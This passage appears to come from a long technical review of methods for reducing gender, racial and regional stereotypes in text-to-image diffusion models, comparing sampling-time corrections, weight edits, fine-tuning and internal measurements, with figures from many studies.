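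The α term gives the method its name but contributed little. With the photographs alone, the average F1 on GeoDE was already 0.446. Those photographs came from the same collections as the scoring images, so some of the gain may reflect similar framing. When the pull toward the photographs was stronger, more of the generated cars faced the camera, as cars do in the photographs. More reassuringly, in a small study, people in five countries chose the new images as closer to real photographs in variety 1.44 times as often as they chose the unmodified model's images.

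One of the comparison methods used guidance to push the image away from the region's name, and this alone raised the average F1 on GeoDE to 0.420. Generated pictures of an object apparently become more like real ones from a region when the region's name influences them less. The only evidence on stereotypes themselves is visual inspection, in which cars and cooking pots in Africa looked less dilapidated. Askari Hemmat and colleagues caution that the method may not always remove harmful representations in the underlying model.

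*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) introduces SelfDebias, which doesn't need a named bias either, or any real photographs. Like experiments that amplify culture-related neurons, it alters the model's internal activity during generation. It first makes 2,000 images for a prompt, records the activity in the middle of the denoising network, and trains a small network to translate that activity into CLIP's image space, where it sorts the images into clusters. When it later generates a batch, it estimates which cluster each unfinished image will fall into and adjusts the activity until the batch is spread over the clusters in the desired proportions (equal by default).

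For faces made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two main clusters matched men and women. The imbalance between them, measured as √2 · |p − 0.5| where p is one group's share, fell from 0.317 (a split of about 72 to 28) to 0.009 (nearly even). Image quality did not suffer, as the FID, a measure of distance from real images, went from 72.4 to 70.5 (lower is better). Balancing gender, age and race together was harder. The imbalance for race fell only from 0.387 to 0.237, and the FID worsened to 87.1.

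Clusters found for "a photo of a person" also worked for other prompts, reducing the gender skew from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians and from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors. Nobody has reported a regional test of SelfDebias, and its default target of an even spread would not suit one, because it could produce images in which half of all Mexicans wear sombreros. Users can set other proportions, but they then have to identify what each cluster shows and look up the real shares. Korada and colleagues point out that the method can rebalance only what the model already generates.

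### Where the suppression breaks

Most of these tests used short prompts. In *How Bias Binds*, Li and colleagues added objects, such as a scarf, a briefcase or a coloured hat, to prompts about occupations. They compared four debiasing methods, including one of their own, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The study covers only gender. In the table, lower imbalance and higher fidelity to the prompt are better.

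| Method | Imbalance, plain prompts | Imbalance, objects added | Fidelity, plain prompts | Fidelity, objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Context bias control (their own) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

DGDebias steers the half-finished image towards a chosen mix of men and women. For "CEO", its imbalance was 0.04 on plain prompts and 0.61 when the prompts included objects, the largest increase among the five jobs that the paper lists separately. The average imbalance hardly changed, mainly because the method had already failed on plain prompts for several jobs, including mechanics (0.86) and nurses (0.89). Yet in the comparison by Korada and colleagues, who use a different scale, the same method reduced the imbalance for plain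 faces from 0.317 to 0.024.

FairQueue, which changes how the prompt acts at different denoising steps, stayed balanced but often failed to draw what the user asked for. For example, its images of doctors looked much like its images of assistants. The added objects did not cause this, since its fidelity was even lower on plain prompts. Fu and colleagues found nearly the reverse on Stable Diffusion 3, where FairQueue matched prompts better than the unmodified model but scored only 0.197 for gender balance, barely above the model's own 0.167. The two teams used different models, prompts and measures, and any of these could explain the contradiction. Whatever the reason, a good result in one set-up is weak evidence that the method will work in another.

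Added context can bring an association back because several words contribute to it. In CLIP's encoding, "pink" lies close to the average picture of a woman, so both "assistant" and "pink" make the person in "an assistant wearing a pink hat" more likely to be female. A correction fitted to "assistant" addresses only that word's contribution. Information also spreads between neighbouring words, both in the encoder and through cross-attention. When Li and colleagues removed the female direction from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone, the person's apparent gender did not change. When they removed it from the whole phrase "an assistant", or from "a pink hat", a man appeared. Removing it from both phrases at once produced a hat but no person, because the female direction also encodes the presence of a person.

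Suppose a model shows a sombrero in 60% of its images of "a Mexican man", and a method reduces this to 1%. The method has cut the odds from 3:2 to 1:99, dividing them by about 150. If the user adds "playing guitar at a party", and those words multiply the odds by 20, the share rises to about 17%. Some of that rise may be realistic, but a fixed correction doesn't adjust for how much. A method that checks the unfinished image could in principle apply a stronger correction when needed, if its check is still accurate in unfamiliar scenes.

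Added context can also reduce bias. In the unmodified model, the gender imbalance for nurses fell from 0.97 to 0.63 when the prompts included objects, and adding a briefcase made secretaries less uniformly female. The paper's debiasing method also remained effective with added objects, with little loss of fidelity. It removes the gender component from the context words and adds some back whenever the unfinished image leans toward one gender. So a sampling-time method can work with more detailed prompts, at least those its developers had in mind. No comparable test exists for nationalities, where the context words (a wedding, a market, a guitar) often have regional associations of their own.

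Suppression can also fail by acting when it shouldn't. *Unlocking Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Fair Diffusion follows prompts less well when the user explicitly names an attribute. A version targeting regional stereotypes might, with the same fault, leave out a sombrero that the user had asked for.

### Balanced images from the same weights

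Kim and colleagues also make the best case against worrying about whether debiasing removes stereotypes from the model. They argue that Stable Diffusion "inherently possesses fairness" and that the bias arises because the prompt influences denoising too strongly. If they are right, the model can already generate balanced images with its existing weights and only needs better sampling to do so.

Their main evidence is an experiment on four professions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images of the rarer gender in each profession, such as a female doctor, then added noise to each image and had the model denoise it with the neutral prompt "doctor". If the new image still showed a woman, the neutral prompt could evidently produce a female doctor from that starting point. In all four professions, the rarer gender appeared more often than in ordinary generation, and its share moved closer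 to that in the training data.

The experiment is ingenious but doesn't quite prove the point. Noising leaves a trace of the original image as long as ᾱₜ is above zero, and a picture's broad features settle early in denoising, so the model may have reconstructed the woman from that trace. That would show it can draw a female doctor from a hint under a neutral prompt, but not that it often would without one.

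Kim and colleagues' remaining evidence comes from changing the sampler. When they weakened the guidance, the majority gender became less dominant. CADS, a sampling method that blurs the encoded prompt with noise during the early steps, made both the majority gender and the majority race less dominant. Both changes also made the images match their prompts less well, so Kim and colleagues propose a gentler method that adds a randomly chosen attribute to the less meaningful parts of the encoded prompt. They report that it reduces gender bias in three versions of Stable Diffusion with little effect on quality. *Stay Fair!* likewise found that the same weights produce different amounts of bias at different guidance settings.

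These findings are about gender and race, but their logic applies to regions. Stereotypes in generated images come from both the model's weights and the sampler. In the invented example from the first section, raising the guidance from 1 to 2 increased the share of Iranians shown in turbans from 40% to about 98%, but even 40% was far above the real share. Lowering the guidance below 1 would reduce the number of turbans by making the pictures less Iranian altogether. Better sampling can undo the exaggeration that guidance adds, but the model would still have learned to show too many turbans.

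A sampler can only produce pictures that the model's weights make possible, so it also matters whether these include less stereotyped ones. Beneduce and colleagues found that they do for American deserts and small towns, but in other cases they may not. Jha and colleagues found that adding "rich" barely changed Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of Bangladeshis, and Sureddy and colleagues found no red sedans among the generated cars in Africa. The argument from intrinsic fairness is therefore weakest for the places that models portray most narrowly.

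Whether stereotypes also need to be removed from the weights then depends on who controls the sampler. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a correction to every request, test it on long and unusual prompts, and repair it when it fails. If its users get accurate images this way, they gain little from changing the weights as well. With an openly released model, the correction is optional, because anyone can download the weights and run them with ordinary guidance to get the stereotyped images again.

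## Experiments that change the model's weights

Removing a stereotype from an openly released model requires changing its weights, because only corrections in the weights always come with the model. Changing the weights isn't enough, though, because it may have only the same effect as rewriting the prompt. For example, a developer could train a model to treat "a Mexican man" as "a Mexican man in ordinary clothes". Users couldn't switch this correction off, but it might fail when a prompt describes the man in other words, and the model would still associate Mexico with sombreros.

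The experiments below are ordered by how much of the model they change, from a few matrices to entire new versions. Only two of the methods, SCoFT and cultural vectors, target countries, while the others target gender, race or age.

### Editing the cross-attention layers

Each cross-attention layer multiplies the encoded prompt by one matrix to get K, which determines where in the image a word acts, and by another to get V, which determines what the word adds there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only these matrices. For each old matrix W₀, they calculate the new matrix W that minimises

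Σₑ |Wc − v*|² + Σₚ |Wc − W₀c|² + λ|W − W₀|²

Here c is the encoding of a concept. The first sum covers the concepts to edit, and pulls the output for each one towards a chosen target, v*. The second covers concepts to preserve, and penalises any change in their output. The last term discourages changes in general and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, guarantees that the problem has a solution. That solution is an explicit formula, so the edit needs no gradient training and takes less than a minute:

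W = (Σₑ v*cᵀ + Σₚ W₀ccᵀ + λW₀) · (Σₑ ccᵀ + Σₚ ccᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The choice of v* determines what the edit does. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, Gandikota and colleagues set v* to the old output for "art". To balance the people shown for "doctor", they use

v* = W₀(c + α₁a₁ + … + αₙaₙ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the encodings of attributes such as "male" and "female", and the α values set how much of each to add. A program finds these values by trial and error. It generates images, has CLIP classify them, and adjusts each α according to the remaining gap. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired shares, the program moves it to the preserved list, so that later edits don't disturb it.

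Over 35 professions, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or a split of 61 to 39. For librarians it fell from 0.86 to 0.07. The team had edited all 35 professions, so these figures don't show the effect on others. The team also edited for race, but judged the results by eye because classifying race from images is unreliable. They did not test countries. The program accepts any desired share, but its tolerance of five percentage points is too loose for a rare attribute. If the real share of turbans is 0.2%, the program could stop at 5.2%, which is 26 times the real share.

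The formula for v* implies that this edit is shallow. Because W₀ is linear, the edited layers give almost the same output for "doctor" as the old layers would give for the shifted encoding c + α₁a₁ + … + αₙaₙ. Adding the same shift to the encoded prompt at sampling time would therefore produce nearly the same picture. The edit makes that shift permanent but leaves the rest of the denoising network unchanged.

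One can also work out how far the correction spreads. With one edited concept and nothing on the preserved list, the output for any other encoding x becomes

Wx = W₀x + (v* − W₀c) · (c·x) / (|c|² + λ)

Every other prompt therefore gets the same correction, scaled by its overlap with the edited one. Suppose that |c| = 1 and λ = 0.1, and that the edit moves "a Mexican man" away from sombreros. That prompt gets 91% of the intended correction. If "a Guatemalan man" has an overlap of 0.8 and "a guitarist at a wedding in Guadalajara" has an overlap of 0.2 (both numbers are invented), the first gets 73% of the correction, whether it needs it or not, and the second gets only 18%. Putting "a Guatemalan man" on the preserved list would keep that prompt from changing, but it wouldn't increase the correction to the guitarist prompt. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion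 Models* reports the same weakness when such edits are used to erase concepts, with paraphrases consistently getting around them.

Gandikota and colleagues report that the prompt "person" produced 50% men, but "successful person" produced 88%. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, words that the correction doesn't cover can bring a bias back.

Two later comparisons found much less benefit. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested Unified Concept Editing on 50 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the gender gap fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. For a target of 50%, their measure is the same as Gandikota and colleagues', so the formula doesn't explain the disagreement, though different occupations, prompts or classifiers might. *LightFair* (2025) reports that on Stable Diffusion 2.1 the edit slightly increased gender imbalance, from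 0.85 to 0.90.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the method applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, and that edits of this kind vary in how well they isolate their target. The method suits FLUX.1 less well because the text encoding in its joint attention layers changes from layer to layer as it mixes with the image, so later layers have no fixed encoding c to edit.

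### Retraining the text encoder

LightFair changes the text encoder but not the denoising network. In CLIP's space, the encoding of "CEO" is closer to the average picture of a male CEO than of a female CEO, and the reverse is true for "nurse". Across 80 occupations, with 500 images for each, those with a larger difference between the two distances tended to have a larger gender imbalance in their images. In a test on six occupations, the denoising network amplified the encoder's bias.

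The method therefore retrains the encoder to make the distances equal. Its main loss is

ℓ = standard deviation, over the attributes a, of distance("CEO", average picture of a CEO with attribute a)

A second term keeps image quality similar for all groups, and a third stops the encoding of "CEO" from drifting away from pictures of CEOs. The training needs no classifier. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.30 for gender and from 0.54 to 0.18 for race. On 30 occupation prompts with more natural wording, the gender imbalance fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. The method also works for age and can aim for unequal shares, which correcting a regional stereotype would require, but *LightFair* does not test it on countries.

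Unlike most work on debiasing, the paper measures bias inside the model, and it finds that the encodings are less biased after training. However, the measurement is nearly the same quantity that the training minimised. Gonen and Goldberg's word vectors also passed a test of this kind, but they failed a test of which other words were nearby. An equivalent test here would check whether "CEO" is still close to other words associated with men.

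LightFair also keeps the original encoder, which guides the image for the first quarter of the denoising steps before the retrained one takes over. Switching earlier added stray objects to the images. According to the paper, little is lost by waiting, because features such as hair and faces emerge late and gender is barely visible until after that point. Regional stereotypes may form sooner, since they often involve buildings, landscapes and large garments, which are part of the early layout. Dehdashtian and colleagues saw even beards taking shape within the first few steps. If the original encoder has already led the model to put a mosque in the background of an Iranian street, the retrained one may take over too late to remove it.

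### Training towards a chosen distribution

Shen and colleagues adjust the model based on its finished images until they show the desired mix of people. At each training step, the model generates a batch of images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group. The method then works out which images would have to change for the batch to match the target mix with as little change as possible.

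Here is an invented example. A batch of four portraits has probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% of showing a woman, and the target is half women. The program repeatedly draws four random labels from the target distribution and gives the "woman" labels to the faces that already look most like women. The 40% face becomes a woman whenever at least one of the four labels is "woman", which happens in 94% of draws. The 10% face needs at least two such labels (69%), the 5% face three (31%) and the 2% face four (6%). Each image then gets its most frequent label as a training target, and the frequency of that label is the confidence. The loss is

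L = (1/N) · Σᵢ [confidenceᵢ ≥ C] · cross-entropy(classifier(xᵢ), targetᵢ)

The bracket equals 1 if the confidence is at least the threshold C and 0 otherwise. When C is 0.8, only the first and last portraits count. The training pushes the 40% face towards looking like a woman and keeps the 2% face looking like a man. Other terms keep the new images similar to the old ones and the faces realistic.

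The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, so the results measure generalisation. Training the text encoder reduced the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.23. Training for gender and race together reduced the gender gap to 0.16 and the corresponding measure for race from 0.42 to 0.09. The same model was less balanced on 40 prompts with more natural wording, such as one about a bartender making a mint julep. On these, the gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but the race measure fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Training for race alone slightly increased the gender gap, to 0.74, although results varied so much between occupations that this may be chance.

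The method can also be used to target unequal shares. With a target of 25% older people, the share in the model's images averaged 24.8%. In principle, a developer could use a turban classifier to train the model to match the real share of people who wear turbans. Shen and colleagues did not try this, and they say their method does not address subtler cultural biases, such as "appetizing food" producing mostly Western dishes.

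They also compared what happens when they train different parts of the system to reduce gender bias:

| What they trained | Gender gap | Similarity to the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | – |
| Five prompt tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Denoising network | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and denoising network | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The five tokens are vectors that the program puts in front of every prompt. They don't change any of the model's weights, so they are a sampling-time intervention, and anyone who omits them gets the original model back. Yet they reduced the gap almost as much as retraining the text encoder did. A fall from 0.67 to about 0.23 is therefore not evidence of a deep change in the model, though the retrained encoder may still have learned something deeper than a fixed prefix.

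Training the denoising network kept the images most similar to the originals, but apparently in part because the network learned to influence the classifier. For some faces, the classifier predicted one gender while the person looked like the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the prompt tokens or the text encoder instead. Debiasing regional stereotypes this way would carry the same risk, since a network trained against a turban detector could learn to draw turbans that the detector misses.

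### Fine-tuning on images chosen by local people

*SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024) trains the model toward a set of pictures rather than a list of attributes. For each of five countries (China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), the researchers recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person contributed 20 to 30 captioned images, either their own photographs or links from Google searches, giving 150 to 200 per country. The images include traditional and modern examples and cover nine areas of life, including clothing, food, buildings and festivals.

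With so few images, ordinary fine-tuning tends to make the model reproduce its training pictures. One part of SCoFT counteracts this by keeping the model's response to a detailed caption close to its response to several plainer captions of the same picture. The most distinctive part uses the model's own stereotypes as negative examples. For each real photograph, the original model generates a picture with the same depth layout from a plain caption and the country's name. The two images then share their composition, so most of the remaining differences lie in how the model imagines the country. The training loss is

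L = max(0, d(new image, photograph) − λ · d(new image, stereotyped image) + m)

Here d is the distance between two images in the features of a vision network, λ weights the negative example, and m is a margin. The loss is zero only when the new image is closer to the photograph than to the stereotyped version by a sufficient margin. Nobody has to name the stereotype, which is a great advantage because a country's clichés are hard to list.

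Fifty-one people from the five countries judged the results in 766 comparisons. In each one, they ranked four images for the same prompt from 1 (best) to 4. One image came from Stable Diffusion and three came from versions of the fine-tuned model. For stereotypes, the average rank was 2.98 for Stable Diffusion and 1.91 for the full method. For offensiveness, the averages were 3.07 and 1.78. Participants in four countries ranked the full method first overall, while those in India preferred a version without the negative examples. CLIP's score for how well the image matched the prompt fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.799, though participants thought the match had improved.

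This is some of the best evidence that changing the weights makes images of a country less stereotyped, because the judges had experience of the country. But each participant saw only one image per generator and prompt, so they could judge whether that image looked clichéd but not whether the same hat appeared in 99 out of 100 images. The researchers observe that their method tends to modernise images, which could replace a default of run-down buildings with an equally uniform default of new ones. They compared variety only between versions of the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether the original Stable Diffusion was more or less varied.

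Liu and colleagues tested prompts from outside the training set and found that fine-tuning brought the images closer to photographs the model had not seen. They also give an example in which "a photo of a person", a prompt that names no country, produces more varied people, but they say their method doesn't yet focus on such prompts. They did not look for the old associations inside the fine-tuned model or try to bring the stereotypes back. The method trains small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA, and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the add-on as a separate file can run the model without it.

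They also found that training worked best when it adjusted the model through the first of their 20 denoising steps, and less well through the last or a random one. They conclude that important cultural information appears early in denoising, which is another reason to doubt that switching encoders late, as LightFair does, would work for countries.

### Cultural vectors

Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, fine-tune the whole denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each country. They then subtract the original weights θ₀ from the new ones. The difference, τ, is the cultural vector, and the user decides how much of it to add back:

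θ = θ₀ + α · τ

The model is the original at α = 0 and fully fine-tuned at α = 1. The best results came at about α = 0.7. Higher values made the pictures more exaggerated, and at α = 2 the pictures could become incoherent.

The main benchmark covers social activities, such as shaking hands, in 16 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each image from 1 to 5 for cultural alignment (higher is better) and for exaggeration and hallucination (lower is better). Of these ratings, exaggeration comes closest to measuring regional stereotypes. One of the paper's examples is a handshake in Iran with a mosque in the background that was not in the prompt.

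| | Alignment, main test | Exaggeration, main test | Alignment, new activities | Exaggeration, new activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.42 | 2.35 |
| Cultural vector, synthetic images | 4.56 | 2.00 | 3.70 | 2.44 |
| Cultural vector, real images | 3.89 | 1.94 | 3.51 | 2.42 |
| Full fine-tuning, synthetic images | 4.49 | 2.39 | 3.62 | 2.78 |

In the main test, the vector improved the ratings for both alignment and exaggeration. The team also held back ten activities per country during training to test the vector on new ones. There, it still improved alignment, though much less. Exaggeration rose slightly, by 0.09, which could be chance with only 160 prompts. Even so, there is no sign that the reduction in exaggeration carried over to new activities. The model seems to have learned to depict particular activities better without losing its tendency to exaggerate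 the country.

The training images may be partly responsible. Three commercial image generators made the 100 images for each country, and such systems produce stereotypes too. Alsudais, for instance, found traditional dress in about half of DALL-E 3's cooking scenes. But vectors trained on real photographs did no better on the new activities, and local annotators preferred the results of training on synthetic images in 62.1% of direct comparisons.

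Correcting one country can also affect others. When the team averaged the vectors of 15 countries and applied the average to the sixteenth, exaggeration rose from 2.28 to 2.46. Giving more weight to culturally similar countries brought it down to 2.19, and people in 10 of 11 countries ranked the resulting images above those of the original model. A single model that serves all countries would therefore need more than a simple combination of the separate corrections.

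Malakouti and colleagues tried training just one block in the second half of the network. This gave most of the gain in alignment (4.39) and even less exaggeration (1.88) than training the whole network. They also compared the network's internal activity with and without each vector. The changes for the 16 countries were concentrated in about three independent directions, out of a possible 16, so much of what the vectors add must be common to many countries. This shared part could be a general improvement in how the model draws social scenes, or the look of the commercial generators. These measurements describe what the training added, so they don't show whether the old link between Iran and mosques is any weaker. The gains could equally come from new knowledge on top of it.

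### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Developers change a model most thoroughly when they train a new version. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, both from late 2022, with Stable Diffusion XL from July 2023. The comparison is a natural experiment on what happens to stereotypes when nearly all the weights change, but it is confounded because the training data, the text encoders and, for XL, the size of the denoising network changed at the same time.

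| | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe images | 0.209 | 0.144 | 0.113 |
| Gender bias for ten occupations (maximum 0.5) | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.490 |
| Men among images of cooks | 55% | 72% | 100% |
| Most common group for "poor person" | Black, 47% | Black, 57% | Asian, 71% |
| Most common group for "illegal person" | Latino, 90% | Black, 63% | Asian, 67% |

The developers filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.1, and the model produced unsafe images less often. They did not filter out stereotypes, and gender bias grew. The filter may have contributed to that growth, since OpenAI found that filtering explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data made its models generate fewer images of women. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the filter increased the bias.

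Negative racial stereotypes persisted or moved to other groups. In all three versions, "terrorist" mostly produced people who looked Middle Eastern. "Poor person" and "illegal person" moved from one non-white group to another, and almost none of these pictures showed white people. Yet the average racial imbalance for such descriptions fell slightly, from 0.170 to 0.154. Someone who looked only at this average, or only at the share of Latino people in images of an "illegal person", would have seen improvement. The exact percentages are uncertain because each prompt had only 50 images and the two race classifiers agreed on only 56% of them. Human annotators helped settle the rest.

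To study regional stereotypes, the team used CLIP to compare images from neutral prompts with images from prompts that named a continent or nationality, and identified signs of poverty by eye. All three versions showed "an African man", his car, his house and his kitchen in poverty. Adding "fancy" to the house prompt made no difference in the first two versions. In XL it worked for "African", "Congolese" and "Zimbabwean" but not for "Ethiopian". The newer XL follows explicit requests better, but it still shows an African man in poverty by default.

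Even the successful filter removed its target only partly. Version 2.1 produced fewer sexual images for openly sexual prompts but still drew nude women when a prompt named certain artists. If a concept can survive training-data filtering through its associations, a stereotype that nobody filtered for is even more likely to survive.

### Whether deeper changes reach the root

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls prompt engineering "a superficial patch rather than a cure". It says that deeper interventions such as fine-tuning "address root causes", and that Unified Concept Editing effectively unlearns specific stereotypes.

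If this means that the methods act at a place where bias enters the system, it is true. Text encoders and cross-attention layers do carry stereotyped associations into the image. But the survey makes the same claim for methods that only adjust the encoded prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so "root" evidently refers to a place in the system and not to whether the association has gone. The second meaning would need evidence like this:

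| Method | Result on new prompts | Effect on other attributes or places | Measured inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | "Successful" still brings in a male bias | Race improved, judged by eye | Nothing |
| LightFair | Gender effect much weaker on natural wording | Also works for race and age | Distances that the training had made equal |
| Fairness fine-tuning | Good on new occupations, weak for race on natural wording | Gender gap slightly larger after training for race | Nothing |
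| SCoFT | Closer to unseen photographs | More varied people for "a person", in examples | Nothing |
| Cultural vectors | Alignment better, exaggeration slightly worse | Averaged vectors exaggerate other countries | Where and how the network changed |

None of the five studies reports a recovery test on its debiased model. Other researchers have recovered content from models edited with Unified Concept Editing, though their tests were on erased objects and styles.

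There is still a good practical case for changing the weights. The fairness fine-tuning also worked on occupations that weren't in its training data, and the people who judged SCoFT's images found them less stereotyped. Corrections in the weights also require no extra computation when generating an image, and most users of a downloaded model will never try to undo them. These are reasons to expect broad and convenient suppression of stereotypes, but they don't justify saying that the model has "unlearned" them.

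According to the survey, the field has no standard benchmark for debiasing, and improvised measures can hide damage elsewhere. The survey recommends that a benchmark cover bias reduction, image quality, faithfulness to the prompt, unseen concepts and side effects. A model could do well on all five and still return to its old stereotypes after a short round of further training.

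## Measurements inside the model

Of the studies that changed model weights, only LightFair measured whether an association had weakened inside the model. Other researchers have looked inside models to find where stereotypes come from. Finished images can only partly reveal this. For example, Urman and colleagues used a prompt-swapping experiment to trace some Indian tropes to the image models, but not to any particular part of them.

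Internal evidence can support claims of correlation, causal influence or removal. If a pattern of activity is strong whenever a model draws an Iranian in a turban, the pattern correlates with the turbans. If weakening the pattern makes turbans rarer, the pattern also has a causal influence on the images. Removal is a stronger claim, because it requires that the turbans not come back after someone deletes the pattern.

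### Scores for three nationalities

Dehdashtian and colleagues' OASIS measurements start with finished images, 2,000 for each nationality and model. The table shows the stereotype score in percentage points, averaged over the five attributes they list for each nationality. The highest-scoring attribute is in brackets.

| Nationality | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
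| Iranian | 47 (beard, 63) | 55 (turban, 69) | 31 (beard, 50) |
| Mexican | 32 (moustache, 53) | 9 (man, 37) | 32 (moustache, 60) |
| Indian | 8 (man, 28) | 9 (man, 27) | 8 (tilak or bindi, 37) |

The newer models are better in some cases, but Stable Diffusion 3 is worse than its predecessor for Iranians, and FLUX.1 is no better for Mexicans. Naming a nationality can bring back a bias that seemed to be shrinking. Stable Diffusion 3 showed men in 78% of its images of doctors, down from 93% in Stable Diffusion 2, but the share was 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers balanced the training data for doctors, and point out that nobody can balance it for every combination of job and nationality.

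They also report that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with a smaller internet footprint, measured by the number of internet users. India has 881 million, Mexico 97 million and Iran 78 million, and both the average and the highest scores fall as that number rises. The claim is plausible but weakly supported. With three countries, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The pattern also fails for FLUX.1, whose average score in the table is slightly higher for Mexicans than for Iranians. Several of the scores rest on assumed real-world shares. The number of internet users is also a poor substitute for the number of captions in the training data. One of the caption collections described earlier mentions Norway more often than Mexico, even though Mexico has far more people online.

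### Words that reproduce the cliché

Dehdashtian and colleagues also searched for attributes beyond their list of stereotypes that FLUX.1 associates with a nationality. They sorted the images for a nationality into clusters and picked out those with a shared stereotyped look. A language model then added two word fragments to the phrase "This is a photo of", and a search kept the endings that CLIP rated closest to the images. The endings included "Imam" and "Sheikh" for Iranians, "brero" (a piece of "sombrero") for Mexicans, and "Democrat" and "border counselor" for Americans. When given such phrases, FLUX.1 produced images much like those for the nationality itself.

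The search does not read FLUX.1's internal activity, although the paper describes the results as the model's internal associations. It finds words that CLIP matches to pictures, so some of the associations may be CLIP's. The final check also tests the less troubling direction, from the associated word to the nationality. Drawing an Iranian-looking cleric for "Imam" may reflect something accurate about Iran, whereas the stereotype is drawing a cleric for "Iranian".

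### When the stereotype appears

OASIS does use internal activity to find out how much of a stereotype each denoising step adds. In flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the network predicts a velocity v at each step, which is the direction in which to change the unfinished image x. To measure age, for example, the researchers also run the same step with a description of an old person and with one of a young person, and compare:

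δ = v(x, "old") − v(x, "young")

index = v(x, prompt) · δ ÷ (|v(x, prompt)| · |δ|)

The index is the cosine of the angle between the step the model takes and δ, the direction from young to old. It is positive if the step makes the person look older, negative if it makes them look younger, and zero if it does neither. Because it is a cosine, the index measures how closely a step aligns with a stereotype but not how far the step moves the image. For example, if δ is (1, 0), steps of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both score 0.6.

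FLUX.1 added much of the beard, the traditional clothes and the sombrero at the first step. In one image of an Iranian, the beard and age formed within three steps and the gender at the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. In an average over 100 Stable Diffusion 3 images of Iranians, the turban also appeared early. The scores varied little at the first step and more over the next few, which Dehdashtian and colleagues interpret as the model correcting some of what it had just added.

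They also extended the first step in a straight line to preview the finished picture. For Iranians the preview showed a turban and a beard even when the finished image had neither, and for Mexicans it showed a faint sombrero. They conclude that the models are predisposed to stereotypes. But they also note that the earliest steps point towards the average of everything the model might draw. If 38% of FLUX.1's images of Iranians contain a turban, we would expect a blurred turban in the average. The preview may therefore add little to a count of turbans in the finished images.

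These findings are all correlational, since OASIS changes nothing inside the model. Still, the timing adds to the doubts about methods that correct late, such as LightFair.

### One foreign letter

Earlier work on the text encoder tested cause and effect by changing single characters in prompts. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek and colleagues replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with the Greek capital alpha, which looks identical. DALL-E 2 then drew cities with Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. Replacing the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic character changed the women's faces, clothes and jewellery.

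CLIP encodes characters from the same script close together. To locate the effect, the researchers subtracted the encoding of a Latin character from that of a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the encoding of an ordinary English prompt. Stable Diffusion's images shifted towards the same regional tropes, even though the prompt contained no foreign character. This is evidence that the encoding causally influences the images, because only the encoding changed while the prompt and the denoising network stayed the same.

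They also retrained the encoder for 500 steps to treat five such characters as a Latin "o". Nearly all of the characters' effect disappeared, and image quality hardly changed. The paper calls this "unlearning", but the training also kept the encodings of ordinary Latin-only prompts close to the originals. Ordinary words such as "Korean", the main trigger of the stereotype, should therefore produce much the same pictures as before. Even without this retraining, the characters' effect weakens in longer prompts and can vanish.

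Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, extended the question from single letters to whole prompts. They had native speakers translate prompts about people of 171 cultural identities, such as "a German person", into 13 languages, and gave them to seven models. For each image they calculated

score = similarity to images of the same identity − similarity to images from the same language

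A negative score means that the prompt's language shaped the picture more than the identity named in the prompt. Six of the seven models had strongly negative scores in at least two languages, but "strongly" means in the lowest quarter of all model-language pairings, so some pairings had to qualify. With Chinese prompts, FLUX.1's images contained 61.9% of the listed visual stereotypes of Chinese people, whichever nationality the prompt named.

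To see where this happens, the team gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 the encoding from every fourth layer of their text encoders instead of the final encoding. The language's effect on the images was mostly slight in the early layers and grew in the later ones. This fits the idea that the encoder builds up the association, but images from early layers often resemble abstract noise, which leaves little for a language to affect. The team did not try to remove the effect.

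### Features that carry a culture

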